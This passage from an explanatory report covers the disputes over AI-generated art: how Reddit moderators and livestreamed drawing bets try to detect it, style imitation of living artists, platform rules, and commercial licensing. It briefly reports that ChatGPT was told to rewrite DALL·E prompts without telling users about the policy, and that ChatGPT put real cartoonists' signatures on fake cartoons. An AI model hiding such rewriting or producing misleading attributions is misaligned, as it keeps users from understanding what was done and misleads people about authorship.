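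Ten of the 15 feared that AI content would damage relations between members, for example by replacing people's own views and practice with a machine's. Nine complained about its quality, and eight expected it to make spam, trolling and disguised advertising harder to control. Suspicion also caused conflict. A moderator of r/Zelda described comment sections filling up with the same argument about AI art, with some people attacking those who used it and others accusing the attackers of "gatekeeping art".

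Twelve moderators looked for telltale patterns in the post itself. Lloyd and colleagues left out the details to avoid helping people evade the rules, but a moderator of r/itookapicture said AI images often "look like the average of something". Six checked the poster's account, since a sudden change of style or a history typical of spammers made them more suspicious. Four used their knowledge of the subject. On r/museum, an unknown French academic painter from the 16th century would seem suspicious.

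Checking the account could have helped Moran, who had a portfolio to show. It could also have hurt their case, because *A Muse in Warzone* was their first post on r/Art and moderators have little history by which to judge a newcomer.

Three moderators said AI had added to their workload. One from r/AskHistorians said people could post an AI answer in moments, while a moderator had to read all of it to judge it. Avoiding mistakes also took time. Moderators on r/explainlikeimfive sometimes watched a suspected user before acting, and those on r/changemyview tried to talk to the user first. Software saved some effort but was unreliable, and r/WritingPrompts tested one detector that flagged every poem. Seven moderators shared the work with ordinary members, who could report suspicious posts but could also accuse one another.

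Most of the 15 moderators were confident that their methods worked, but they had little way of knowing. Nobody tells moderators about the AI posts they miss, and a person they wrongly ban may simply leave. Lloyd and colleagues also worry about bias, because other research has found that people are more likely to suspect some social groups of using AI.

### How well people can spot AI images

The largest test of whether people can spot AI images suggests they are not very good at it. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed a Microsoft online game in which players judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. In one week of August 2024, about 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgements, and 62% were right.

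That is less impressive than it sounds, because about two-thirds of the pictures players saw were AI-generated, so answering "AI" every time would have scored about 67%. Players also called roughly four in ten of the real pictures AI, going by the study's totals. The three pictures that fooled the most people were all real, and only 12.6% of players recognised as real a photograph of American troops in Afghanistan, which had unusual light and colours.

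How well people can tell AI images from photographs depends on the pictures. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing is not always believing*, found 61% accuracy, while participants in Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, were right about 76% of AI images and 74% of real photographs. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, measured 54% after picking the most convincing of several attempts by Midjourney. People who post AI images also pick their best attempts, so that test may be closer to what moderators face. Participants did better when they looked for longer, which moderators with full queues often cannot do.

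These tests used photographs or realistic images, and painters might do better with paintings. Ha, Passananti and colleagues (2024), in *Organic or Diffused*, tested this with 280 human artworks in seven styles and 350 AI images made to match them. General users were right 59% of the time, 3,803 professional artists 75%, and 13 artists with experience of identifying AI images 83%.

Even these experts mistook about one human work in five for AI, and many were frustrated when they learned their results. They had noticed real mistakes, such as a window latch whose shadow was slightly out of place, but a human artist had made them. Beginners make more mistakes than professionals, so looking for mistakes is probably hardest on people still learning to draw.

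### Why most accusations can be false

Even a fairly good judge will mostly accuse innocent people if very few of the pictures are AI-generated. Suppose people post 10,000 pictures on an art subreddit, and 100 of them (1%) are undisclosed AI images. Nobody knows the true share, but 1% is about twice the share of declared and suspected AI posts that Matatov and colleagues counted. Suppose also that a judge checks every picture, makes errors at the rates Ha and colleagues measured, and accuses the poster whenever a picture seems to be AI-generated.

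| Judge | AI images caught, out of 100 | Human artists accused, out of 9,900 | Accusations that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| General user | 59 | 4,040 | 1.4% |
| Professional artist | 75 | 2,329 | 3.1% |
| Expert | 85 | 2,057 | 4.0% |

The experts catch most of the AI images, but 96% of their accusations are false because human pictures outnumber AI ones 99 to 1. If a share *p* of the pictures is AI-generated, and a judge flags a fraction *t* of those and a fraction *f* of the human ones, the share of accusations that are true is *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*). At the experts' error rates, about 20% of the pictures would have to be undisclosed AI images for half of the accusations to be true.

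People on Reddit accuse far less readily than this, since commenters voiced suspicion about well under 1% of image posts. A more realistic judge, who spoke up only when nearly certain, might catch 50 of the 100 AI images and accuse 1% of the 9,900 human artists. That would still produce 99 false accusations and 50 true ones. For most accusations to be true, the judge would have to accuse fewer than about one innocent artist in 200.

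The example also assumes that the judge sees only the picture. Checking an artist's earlier work or talking with the poster would improve the odds of a correct judgment, which is a good reason for moderators to take the time that some of them described. It is unknown how many of the actual accusations on Reddit were false.

Software can detect AI images better than people can, but it has the same problem when AI images are rare. The best detector that Ha and colleagues tested, a commercial service called Hive, was right 98% of the time and wrongly flagged none of the 280 human works. With a sample of that size, its true rate of false accusations could still be about 1%, which in the example would produce about as many false accusations as true ones. Another detector, Illuminarty, flagged 67% of the human art. People can also disguise AI images. Hive missed about a third of them after the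 researchers ran them through Glaze, the protective tool for artists.

### From the picture to the process

If the finished picture cannot settle the question, the next step is to ask how the artist made it. Moran offered a layered file, which is usually good evidence because painting programs let an artist keep the sketch, colours and corrections on separate layers, whereas image generators normally produce a single flat picture. Someone could paint over an AI image and save the layers, but that takes work and may leave traces, such as a highly finished detail with nothing underneath it.

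Artists have also posted time-lapse recordings that show a picture growing from the first lines. These were harder to fake in 2022 than they are now. In July 2024, Boing Boing reported on Paints-Undo, a set of AI models that takes a finished image and produces a drawing sequence for it, which can include sketching, inking, colouring and even an apparent change of mind partway through. *Painting Change Map as guidance for generating painting processes* (Pobitzer, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to generate realistic videos of a painting in progress while controlling which parts of the canvas change and when.

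A live drawing is harder to fake, particularly if the artist learns the subject only after the broadcast has begun. But unlike files and recordings, it shows only what the artist can draw now, so the audience must infer how the artist made the earlier picture.

### The AI duidu

Some Chinese artists and their customers hold a kind of trial called an AI duidu, or livestreamed drawing bet. For *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026), Shen, Carrera and colleagues interviewed 17 participants. They belonged to a community where people commission anime-style characters, often for birthdays or profile pictures, and expect artists to reject AI publicly.

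According to one participant, people at first asked a suspected artist to draw live, with no money involved. But some artists ran off, and those who proved their innocence got nothing in return, so both sides began to stake money. Neither trusted the other to hold it, so they needed an intermediary.

A duidu, or bet, begins when someone publicly accuses an artist of undisclosed AI use, often on the social network Xiaohongshu. One accuser pointed to a braided chain that broke off where it met a string of beads, a mistake she thought no one drawing by hand would make. Either side can propose the bet, and accused artists did so surprisingly often. Refusing is risky because other members may take it as an admission of guilt, though one accuser said a refusal couldn't settle the question because plenty of artists are socially anxious. Accusers who refuse to bet also lose credibility.

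The two sides then agree on terms and choose an intermediary, usually someone with a good reputation in the community. Stakes are commonly two to three times the artist's commission price, and each side pays its share to the intermediary. Some people bet a public apology instead. Artists sometimes propose high stakes to scare off challengers. Some duidus have no written agreement, and one artist learned only after losing that finishing the drawing by hand was not enough to win.

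During the livestream, the artist draws a subject set by the accuser, usually one that resembles the disputed picture in its character, angle or style. Some accusers reveal the subject only once the stream has started, so the artist has no time to prepare an AI image. A camera may film the artist's hands and desk while the screen is also visible. Two hours became the norm after some early streams ran much longer. Audiences ranged from three or four people to several thousand.

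Finally, experienced members vote on whether the artist used AI in the original picture. Voters usually have to show that they are certified artists on a commission site or have spent money on commissions. They compare the technique in the two pictures, including how the artist drafts, draws lines and chooses colours. In one vote, 157 of 202 people decided that the artist had used AI, and in another, 252 of 287 did. The intermediary then publishes the result and pays the winner.

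### What a duidu can prove

A duidu works best against someone who draws much worse than the disputed picture suggests. Several participants thought this gap in skill was usually obvious, and one said ten minutes of sketching could be enough to reveal it. It works badly against a skilled artist who used AI to save time, because that person can draw a similar picture on demand. Passing the test shows only that the artist could have made the earlier work by hand.

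Failing a livestreamed drawing test is not conclusive either. One accused artist drew for four hours after a full day's work while viewers mocked her, and was only partly satisfied with the result. Others avoided correcting a line in case it looked suspicious. One stream limited bathroom breaks to five minutes. Artists who work slowly, consult references or put a picture aside for a week are at a disadvantage, though these are all ordinary ways to make art.

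Participants also worried that people would cheat by hiring stand-ins or hiding references off camera. One intermediary disappeared with the money, and others reportedly took bribes or worked with the accusers. In one nearly tied vote, the intermediary planned to refund both sides until a prominent artist stepped in.

Participants described ten duidus that accusers won, none that the accused artist won, eight that were cancelled and two still in progress, though some of these may be the same case told by different people. One participant estimated that only "maybe ten or twenty" artists had ever cleared themselves through a duidu. Another thought that accusers won so often because people rarely challenged artists whose work had no visible problems. That may be true, but accusers would also win often if voters tended to believe accusations.

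The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, because there is no independent confirmation of which artists had used AI. Shen and colleagues also interviewed only three accused artists, the people with most reason to complain, compared with 11 accusers and five intermediaries. Two participants had been both accusers and intermediaries, and all 17 were women aged 18 to 32 from a single community.

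### Protecting buyers or harassing artists?

The best argument for this effort is that buyers need protection. Someone who commissions a portrait of a character they invented is paying for a person's time and care, and usually cannot tell whether they got it. One artist who lost a duidu still understood why buyers wanted one, and described a customer who happily posts a new picture online and then hears from strangers that it is AI. Participants did not trust the commission sites to settle such cases, since the sites checked only the finished picture and a few images of the process.

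But many accusers were not the buyers. Five of the 11 came across the disputed pictures in their social media feeds, and Shen and colleagues mention only one who became suspicious when she received her own commission. The moderators of r/Art weren't protecting a buyer either when they banned Moran, whose studio said on its website that it sent clients their pictures at several stages, starting with the sketch. The ban protected r/Art's readers from a picture they might have taken for AI, which is a much weaker reason to punish someone than protecting a buyer.

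Artists who lose a duidu may be blacklisted, lose commissions or lose their certification after mass complaints. These punishments hurt an honest artist who has spent years building a reputation far more than a dishonest seller, who can open a new account and carry on. One accused artist, whose duidu never reached a verdict, reported the online abuse that followed to the police, who opened a case for insult. The community had few ways to restore the reputation of someone it had wrongly accused.

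Most participants still thought duidus were worthwhile, mainly because they discourage artists from secretly using AI. They may be right, but most of them had been on the accusing side, and no one has measured the effect. Buyers can get much of the same protection privately by asking for sketches and approving the picture in stages, as Moran's studio arranged. An artist could fake those too, but that is harder while a customer keeps asking for changes, and a suspicious customer can stop paying without accusing the artist publicly.

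## Was it acceptable to imitate a living artist's style?

Most of the artists who spoke publicly about imitation in 2022 thought it was unacceptable. People who used image generators were more divided, and their views depended on what the imitator had done. They routinely put artists' names in prompts, but training a style model on one person's pictures started arguments even among enthusiasts. Hardly anyone defended passing off an AI picture as the artist's own work, although some people did it.

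### Greg Rutkowski's name

By mid-September 2022, less than four weeks after Stable Diffusion came out, users had put Greg Rutkowski's name in about 93,000 of the prompts tracked by Lexica, a website with over 10 million Stable Diffusion images and prompts. Michelangelo, Picasso and Leonardo da Vinci were each named in about 2,000 or fewer, according to MIT Technology Review's *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he's not happy about it* (2022).

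Rutkowski paints dragons and wizards in a classical manner for games such as *Magic: The Gathering*. He had posted many high-quality pictures on ArtStation and written English alt-text for them, which gave developers accurate captions. Disco Diffusion's ready-made lighthouse prompt then introduced newcomers to his name. Many of them probably typed it, like "trending on artstation", to make a picture look better, not because they wanted his style in particular. In Creative Bloq's *It's terrifying*, he describes his name as a "default prompt" in some generators.

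At first Rutkowski thought the attention might bring him a new audience. Then he searched for his name, to check whether a client had published one of his pieces, and found pictures that carried his name but weren't his. He worried that within a year he would not be able to find his own work online. He didn't blame the people typing his name, for whom it was "a cool experiment", but he saw a threat to artists' careers. He later said his name had been used in more than 400,000 prompts, as PC Gamer reported, and that the copies were burying his originals.

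The harm to Rutkowski came from tens of thousands of pictures, and any single prompt added almost nothing to it. Most of the people who made them had done nothing they would recognise as wrong, which makes it hard to hold any one of them to a norm. Publishing the prompt with the picture probably made the harm worse, because search engines could then connect his name to the picture. Early users considered sharing prompts generous, but the habit helped make his own paintings harder to find.

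Some people went further and signed generated pictures with Rutkowski's name, which confused his fans, according to Creative Bloq. This was forgery, which was already possible without AI.

### Hollie Mengert becomes a model

Google announced DreamBooth, the training method behind most early style models, on 26 August 2022. It withheld the code because malicious people might use the images to mislead viewers. Eleven days later, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business published a version for Stable Diffusion that anyone could use. In *Invasive Diffusion*, Baio (2022) describes training it on 30 photographs of himself in about 20 minutes for $0.40.

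That autumn a Reddit user called MysteryInc152 posted a model on r/StableDiffusion that imitated the style of Hollie Mengert, an illustrator and character designer in Los Angeles. He had trained it on 32 of her illustrations, which took about two and a half hours on a rented graphics chip and cost less than $2. He explained that Stable Diffusion was short of 2D illustration styles, and he released the model under an open licence. Users typed "holliemengert artstyle" to get her style. Mengert found out the next day, when someone emailed her a link.

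MysteryInc152 was Ogbogu Kalu, a Nigerian mechanical engineering student in Canada. He wanted to make a series of comic books, which would have taken him years by hand even if he had been able to draw. He had not previously known Mengert's work. Another Reddit user was trying to train a model on it and getting poor results, so Kalu chose a better set of pictures and trained a model himself.

The most upvoted reply on Reddit set the law aside and asked how Mengert must feel now that thousands of people could copy her style. Kalu answered that using Stable Diffusion was morally no different from training it on one artist. He wrote that anyone who used the program was contributing to "the destruction of the current industry", and that users who thought they were the good guys were deceiving themselves.

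Kalu was more careful when Baio interviewed him. He thought that his model was legal, that courts would probably find the training to be fair use, and that nobody could copyright a style. He also argued that a 4-gigabyte model could not contain the more than 100 terabytes of pictures it was trained on. When Baio asked whether the artist should have any say, Kalu paused, then conceded that this case was "rather different", because it "directly uses the work of the artists themselves to replace them". But he still considered the result transformative, and said that if courts agreed, artists wouldn't really have a say.

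Kalu's argument about file sizes is good for Stable Diffusion as a whole but weak for his own model. A four-gigabyte file cannot hold billions of pictures, but it can easily hold the 32 he trained his on. A model trained on one person's work is therefore more likely to reproduce something close to an original. Taichi Kakinuma, a Japanese lawyer who specialises in AI, told Nieman Lab that this was a particular risk with generators built to imitate a single artist.

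Mengert called the model "invasive" and said she would have refused permission. She could not have given permission for all of the illustrations anyway, because clients such as Disney and Penguin Random House owned some of them. She also didn't think the model was very good. It picked up her brush textures and some of her colours and shapes, but she prided herself on expressive, likeable characters and couldn't see herself in the ones it made. She was most bothered that her name was attached to it, and she suspected that its maker had thought of her as a brand rather than a person.

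The day after their interview, Kalu asked Baio how Mengert had reacted to the model. When Baio told him, Kalu replied, "That's fair enough." He had used her name because he didn't want to seem to be hiding whose work it was. Two minutes later he renamed the model "Illustration-Diffusion" and added a note that she had no connection with it. Two days after that, he released another model, trained on 40 images by the comic book artist James Daly III.

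The disapproval on Reddit changed little. Kalu dropped the name but kept making style models, and other people were posting new ones every day.

### Kim Jung Gi and Mimic

Kim Jung Gi, a South Korean comic artist famous for drawing huge scenes from memory in front of an audience, died on 3 October 2022 at 47. Within days, a former game developer who called himself 5you collected Kim's drawings from Google Images, trained a model on them and shared it on Twitter as a tribute. The comic book writer Dave Scheidt called people like him "vultures" who were copying Kim's style and "demanding credit". 5you told Nieman Lab that he had received death threats.

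Critics objected that 5you had treated Kim as a style rather than a person, and had done so while people were mourning him. Loss of income does not explain their anger, because the model could not take work from an artist who had died. Haruka Fukui, a manga artist in Tokyo, told Nieman Lab that she would accept personal use of her own art but would consider suing anyone who ignored her stated wishes and made money from it. She thought people should ask the family of an artist who had died.

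Mimic, an AI image service from the Japanese company Radius5, opened on 29 August 2022. Its terms allowed artists to upload only their own illustrations, or ones they held the rights to, and gave them the rights to the generated pictures. But no software enforced those terms, and people soon uploaded other artists' drawings. Automaton's *New AI image generating service in Japan stirs debate* reports that Radius5 suspended the service on 30 August. By that evening the launch tweet had about 28,000 quote tweets, many of them from artists forbidding the use of their work, and "No AI learning" was trending in Japanese. Some artists added the phrase to their profiles and complained about how many prohibitions they now had to list there.

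In September Radius5 announced a stricter version. It would examine applicants' Twitter accounts and admit only people it judged to be uploading their own work. Everyone could see the training pictures and the results, which would carry large watermarks, and users could not delete them for 48 hours, so artists could check for stolen drawings. People online received these plans well, according to Automaton's *AI image generator "mimic" renews its anti-fraud policies after receiving criticism* (2022). The basic idea of the service had not changed, which suggests that many critics had objected to the lack of permission rather than to machine imitation itself.

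On Mimic's first day, some critics abused the artists who had helped to test it, all of whom had taken part willingly. These critics seem to have thought that artists who cooperated were harming other artists. On that view, an artist's consent does little to settle whether imitating their style is acceptable.

### Does style belong to everyone?

Artists have long learned by copying, and Rutkowski paints in a style that earlier painters developed. If he owned his style, those painters might have a claim on his work. Google argued to the U.S. Copyright Office that protecting style would shrink the stock of ideas available to all artists. Ownership of styles would also probably benefit large studios, which can afford to sue, more than freelance illustrators. Japanese publishers had long tolerated *doujinshi*, fan-made comics that reuse their characters, so it was awkward for the fans who drew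 them to complain about copying.

Critics reply that human imitators are slow. Several people told the Copyright Office that the time and labour imitation required used to limit the harm an imitator could do, and that AI had removed this limit. A reader who commented on Baio's article objected instead that a person can learn from looking, while a developer cannot build the model without the actual files. Another reader answered that in both cases information passes from one artist's work to someone else's.

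This argument defends someone who types Rutkowski's name to make a picture for fun well enough, since a fan with a pencil could do much the same. It is less convincing for a style model, because its maker lets thousands of people imitate the artist without having learned anything from them. It doesn't excuse passing off an image as Rutkowski's work at all, since anyone can paint like him without signing his name.

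### Consent and the fear of replacement

Kalu himself conceded that his model used artists' work to replace them, which is the case for requiring their consent. Someone who spent years learning to draw like Mengert might take a few of her commissions, but a free model can compete for all of them at once, and this one was made from her work without anyone asking or paying her.

But Mengert objected even though she doubted that the model could do her job. It is also unclear who should give consent. Disney could have licensed the pictures it owned, but Mengert was the one with a career to lose. If the objection is that the model could replace her, Kalu should have asked her even if Disney had agreed.

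Kalu's best reply was that Stable Diffusion had also used artists' work without permission, so its users had no standing to criticise him. He was right about the permission. In 2022 Carolyn Henderson, who manages the work of her husband, the painter Steve Henderson, asked Stability AI to remove his pictures, and the company did not respond. But Stable Diffusion would have worked much the same if any one artist had been missing from its training data, whereas Kalu's model could not have been made without Mengert's pictures and its only purpose was to imitate her.

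The objection is therefore strongest against style models. Someone who only types an artist's name into a prompt takes nothing from the artist beyond what the developer already took, so the complaint about permission applies mainly to the developer.

### Was the name the real problem?

Rutkowski and Mengert complained about the use of their names. When generated images carry an artist's name, people searching for the artist find pictures the artist did not make, and the artist becomes associated with whatever strangers choose to generate. An anonymous artist told the Copyright Office that on 29 November 2023 the top Google result for the American artist Kelly McKernan was an AI imitation. Imitators also lose very little by removing the name, as Kalu showed.

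However, removing an artist's name from a model can make matters worse by hiding the source of the style. Early users of image generators had expected people to credit one another, and Kalu had used Mengert's name partly to be open about his source. After he renamed the model, her influence was harder to see, though the model was still trained on her illustrations. Baio wrote on Mastodon that Kalu seemed to think the use of her name was the only legitimate objection and had just removed the attribution. Mengert clearly had other objections, and would have refused permission in any case.

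The use of an artist's name explains why passing off is wrong and much of what went wrong for Rutkowski, but not why people objected to training a model on someone's pictures, the practice that divided people most.

### How pixiv and Adobe wrote rules about style

Pixiv's new terms of 31 May 2023 addressed style by barring members from repeatedly posting AI imitations of a particular person's work, likeness or voice. Posting a single imitation does not break this rule. Members also may not distribute or sell tools or models that help others to post such imitations repeatedly. The company had received a growing number of inquiries about harmful uses of AI, and it said it had consulted experts and surveyed users beforehand.

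Pixiv explained that continued copying of a style "integral to the creative identity of a specific creator" seriously threatens that person's activities. This is close to the argument about replacement, and the word "repeatedly" fits the way the harm to Rutkowski built up. Pixiv also widened its rule on impersonation to cover conduct that could mislead people, even when the member meant no harm. Pixiv decides what violates either rule. According to Automaton, many users welcomed the changes, though some thought they did not go far enough.

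A separate clause bans using AI trained on members' posts in ways that harm those members, unless they have given permission. The guidelines also forbid repeatedly copying someone's style as a prank or out of malice, with or without AI. This second rule restricts a little of the imitation that its defenders wanted to protect, but it still allows a student to copy an admired artist in order to learn.

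Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters*, last updated in June 2026, bars people who sell AI-generated pictures on Adobe Stock from putting an artist's name in the prompt, title or keywords, and from writing "in the style of" or "inspired by". The rule covers dead artists as well as living ones, along with films, comics and characters such as Spiderman.

Adobe's policy gives no reason for the rule. A rule meant only to protect artists' livelihoods would not need to cover Spiderman, so Adobe was probably worried at least partly about legal trouble for itself and its customers. Adobe can read titles and keywords, but it usually has to take the seller's word about the prompt.

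### Limits in the generators themselves

In November 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2, and the prompt "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" no longer had its usual effect. "What did you do to Greg," one user asked, as quoted in PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Releases Controversial New Version* (2022). Many people took the change as a concession to artists.

The names of artists and celebrities lost much of their influence on images in Stable Diffusion 2, mostly as a side effect of a change to the text model, which turns a prompt into numbers that guide the picture. The first version used OpenAI's CLIP, which had learned from a great many captions containing such names. Stability AI replaced it with an open version trained on LAION's data, which had far fewer. Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, denied that it had removed artists' work or restricted their names,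 according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. He told users who wanted the artists back to add them back with further training.

According to Fortune (2022), Mostaque was less keen to discuss whether the company had also hoped to avoid lawsuits. Either way, he was encouraging people to do what Kalu had done. Someone later made a model of Rutkowski's style, although Rutkowski and other artists had asked Stability AI to remove their work (Harrison Dupré, in *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System*).

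In October 2023, OpenAI's DALL·E 3 refused requests for pictures in the style of a living artist, and the company kept a list of names to block. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) attributes this to "important questions and concerns within the creative community". This policy is the clearest case of a toolmaker citing artists' objections as the reason for a rule.

Willison published the instructions that ChatGPT followed when it wrote prompts for DALL·E 3. They ruled out naming any artist whose last work was less than 100 years old, which excluded Picasso as well as living artists. But ChatGPT was to replace the name with three adjectives describing the artist's style, and to add an art movement or period and the artist's usual medium, so the image could still keep much of the artist's look. ChatGPT was not to mention the policy to the user.

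This would satisfy someone who objects only to the use of an artist's name. It does little for an artist who objects to the imitation itself. A user who asked for a dragon in Rutkowski's style might also get a similar one without learning why Rutkowski's name was missing.

| | Artist's name in a prompt | Style models | Passing off |
|---|---|---|---|
| pixiv, May 2023 | Allowed, unless the user repeatedly posts imitations of one person | Sharing banned if they help people post such imitations | Banned |
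| Adobe Stock, June 2026 | Banned for living and dead artists | No specific rule | Artists' names banned in titles and keywords |
| Stable Diffusion 2, November 2022 | Allowed, but less effective | Encouraged | Banned where illegal |
| DALL·E 3, October 2023 | Refused for living artists | Users could not train the program | No specific rule on signatures |

Outside these companies, the norm was still weak. A co-author of a 2024 book on writing prompts replaced every example in it that named a living artist with one from the public domain. In O'Reilly's *Beyond Imitation*, the co-author calls this a higher standard than most prompt writers held themselves to, but expects it to become the norm.

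### The Studio Ghibli pictures of March 2025

On 25 March 2025 OpenAI put a much better image generator into ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a "conservative approach" to artists' styles and a refusal of requests to imitate living artists. Within two days of the launch, people were turning family photographs and memes into scenes in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio behind *Spirited Away*.

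OpenAI said it still refused to imitate the styles of individual living artists but permitted "broader studio styles". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, changed his profile picture to a Ghibli-style portrait. The White House later posted a Ghibli-style picture of a crying woman being deported, according to the University of Sydney (2025). TechSpot (2025) reported that most social media responses in the trend's first days were positive.

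OpenAI's distinction between a studio's style and a living artist's has some merit, since hundreds of people work on an animated film and no one of them owns the result. But *Inside the history of ChatGPT's viral Studio Ghibli-style images* (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025) describes the look as that of the studio's living founder, Hayao Miyazaki, then 84. Users could get that look by naming his company instead of him.

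The arguments of 2022 lead to different conclusions about Ghibli-style images. Such images were unlikely to draw audiences away from the studio's films, so the worry about replacement was weaker than it had been for Mengert. As far as anyone knew, permission was still missing, and OpenAI did not answer when reporters asked whether it had a licence. The illustrator Karla Ortiz, who was suing other makers of image generators, accused OpenAI of using Ghibli's name and reputation to promote its products.

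Many people quoted Miyazaki calling AI animation "an insult to life itself". He said this in 2016, after watching a demonstration in which a writhing body dragged itself along by its head. He also said he would never want the technology in his own work, but he was not talking about people imitating his style. Studio Ghibli had not commented on the trend by 27 March 2025.

The norm held where OpenAI had built it into the program. In *GPT 4o image generation Hitting the "content policies" restrictions on literally EVERYTHING*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user could not get a picture in the style of the photographer Alex Webb. A reply suggested describing the look with adjectives and photography terms instead, much as ChatGPT had done for DALL·E 3. Even the rule on studio styles was applied inconsistently at first. The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio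 styles* found that some requests for Ghibli pictures brought a copyright warning and others worked.

Where the program allowed imitation, a sense of what was proper did not stop millions of people from doing it. That is weak evidence that the norm against it had collapsed, because the norm had never spread much beyond artists and the people who argued with them, and most ChatGPT users had taken no part in the arguments of 2022. Janu Lingeswaran, a German entrepreneur who turned a photograph of his cat into a Ghibli character, wasn't thinking much about the ethics and was considering hanging the result on the wall.

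### What the law protects

In July 2024 the U.S. Copyright Office recommended against protecting style in a proposed federal law on digital replicas, which are realistic AI copies of a person's voice or appearance. Copyright protects the way an artist expresses an idea but not the idea itself, and the Office groups style with ideas. It added that an artist's style is usually hard to define apart from particular works, so the limits of the protection would be hard to determine.

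The Copyright Office took artists' complaints seriously and thought other laws might help them. An AI picture can infringe copyright if it copies protected parts of a particular work as well as the style. Training a generator on an artist's own pictures so that it imitates them may also support an infringement claim. The Lanham Act, the main American trademark law, prohibits passing off, and state laws on the commercial use of a person's identity may give a performer's style some protection. The Office also noted that some developers had begun refusing requests for living artists' styles, citing DALL·E 3. It did not rule out changing its mind if these protections proved inadequate.

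In May 2025 the Office went a little further, suggesting in a draft report on AI training that imitating a style could harm an artist's market even when no single picture was too similar to an original. That harm would weaken a developer's claim to fair use. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler pointed out that neither the Copyright Act nor binding case law contains this idea. The Office had not issued a final version by July 2025, according to HHR Art Law (2025).

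Under Japanese copyright law, AI images are generally a problem only when they are identical or very close to a training picture. Pixiv's ban on repeated imitation therefore went beyond what the law required.

Existing law and the communities agree most about passing off, but AI has complicated even that. The journalist Tom May (October 2026) reported in *Now AI isn't just faking art, it's faking artists' signatures as well* that ChatGPT was putting real cartoonists' names on fake *New Yorker* cartoons. One, of Dolly Parton and Tim Curry in heaven, carried the "BLOPER" signature of the cartoonist Brendan Loper. Someone could post such a picture without noticing the signature and mislead people by accident. Pixiv's 2023 rule would cover that person, because it applies to misleading conduct even if it is unintentional.

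## Who was allowed to sell AI images?

By late summer 2022, Midjourney let paying members sell the pictures they made, and OpenAI let anyone who used DALL·E do the same. Finding a shop that would accept the pictures was harder. Getty Images refused them, Shutterstock changed its policy at least twice that autumn, and pixiv kept AI images in its gallery but later stopped people from charging fans for them. In the United States, an unedited AI picture generally had no copyright, so sellers could not stop others from selling it too.

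### What the toolmakers allowed

When Midjourney opened to the public in July 2022, Vice described its $10 and $30 plans as non-commercial. Anyone who used Midjourney's images in a blockchain project also had to pay the company 20% of any revenue above $20,000 a month, so an artist who sold $30,000 of NFTs in a month would have owed $2,000.

Midjourney had dropped the royalty by 28 August. Under the terms of that date, which Heidorn copied in full, paying members owned their pictures, though Midjourney kept a permanent right to use them. People on the free trial got a Creative Commons licence that let them share the pictures with credit but not earn money from them.

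Anyone using Midjourney for a company with more than $1 million a year in revenue needed the $600-a-year corporate plan. According to Midjourney's *Billing and Licensing*, a help page from the test period, the $30-a-month plan with the $20-a-month privacy option cost the same over a year but included 50% more fast computing time, so larger companies in effect gave up computing time in exchange for a licence.

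On 20 July 2022, OpenAI gave DALL·E users the right to sell their pictures, including those they had already made as testers. OpenAI's help page *Commercialization Questions* adds that users could sell the pictures as NFTs and remove the DALL·E watermark.

But OpenAI kept ownership of the images. Andres Guadamuz, who teaches intellectual property law at the University of Sussex, quoted the clause "OpenAI owns all Generations" that month on the blog TechnoLlama. Users got the exclusive right to reproduce and display their pictures, but lost it if they broke OpenAI's content policy and did not correct the violation. Guadamuz noticed that OpenAI relied on contract and did not claim copyright, probably because its lawyers doubted that any existed. Quartz pointed out that serious artists would be unlikely to use Photoshop if Adobe could take back their work.

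In early November OpenAI gave users "full ownership rights", in a message that Nono.MA (2022) reproduced. The company attributed the change to improvements in its safety systems, which suggests that it had kept ownership partly to punish misuse. The terms that OpenAI (2023) issued the following March assigned users "all its right, title and interest" in the output. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) adds "if any" to that promise.

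OpenAI also relaxed its rule on disclosure. In August 2022 a reader of Guadamuz's blog quoted a term that required users to mark shared images as AI-generated and credit OpenAI. When another reader asked in March 2023 whether a book had to mention its DALL·E pictures, Guadamuz replied, "Not any more". Today OpenAI forbids users to present its output as human-made, and Midjourney forbids them to mislead people intentionally about where a picture came from, but neither company requires a label on every picture.

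### Three stock agencies, three rules

Plagiarism Today's *Why Getty Banned AI Images (For Now)* explains why Getty had more to lose from a legal mistake than the art sites that banned AI images in the same month. American law generally protects a site that hosts its users' pictures, as long as it removes infringing ones when the owner complains. But Getty chooses the pictures it offers, licenses them to customers, and promises to cover those customers against copyright claims, which is largely what they pay for.

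Hyperallergic's *Citing Copyright Concerns, Getty Images Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes Getty's two reasons for the ban. The first was the copyright status of generated pictures, which matters because an agency cannot license rights that nobody holds. The second was the pictures and captions used in training. If a generated picture closely resembled a training picture, the owner of the original could sue Getty or its customer, and neither Getty nor the uploader could have foreseen this. Many of Getty's customers are also news organisations, for which a realistic picture of something that never happened is dangerous regardless of copyright.

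Craig Peters, Getty's chief executive, told Hyperallergic that the ban on AI images affected very few pictures in the company's creative library. Getty still accepted 3D renderings and work edited in Photoshop, and it relied on users to report AI images that got through.

Shutterstock took longer to decide. In September 2022 it deleted the AI images by Kristina Kashtanova, an artist who used Midjourney, saying that it "does not accept machine-generated content". Five hours later it restored them. A spokesperson then told Quartz that the company was accepting AI images, but that this "may change at a moment's notice".

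On 25 October, Shutterstock (2022) announced that it would build DALL·E into its site and start a fund to pay artists whose work had been used in AI datasets. It also stopped accepting AI images from contributors, on the grounds that no individual could claim authorship of them. Customers could therefore buy AI images from Shutterstock itself but not from its contributors.

This arrangement suited Shutterstock's business. It knew which generator had made each picture, and it had already earned money from the training. According to Freethink's *Shutterstock will sell AI images — and compensate artists*, the company had licensed pictures to OpenAI in 2021 to help train DALL·E 2, and the photographers and illustrators who made them had apparently not heard about it or received a share. Shutterstock later said that the fund had paid hundreds of thousands of artists, but that figure doesn't show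 how much each of them got. By then it was also offering its largest customers legal cover for AI images, which Getty had felt unable to promise in 2022.

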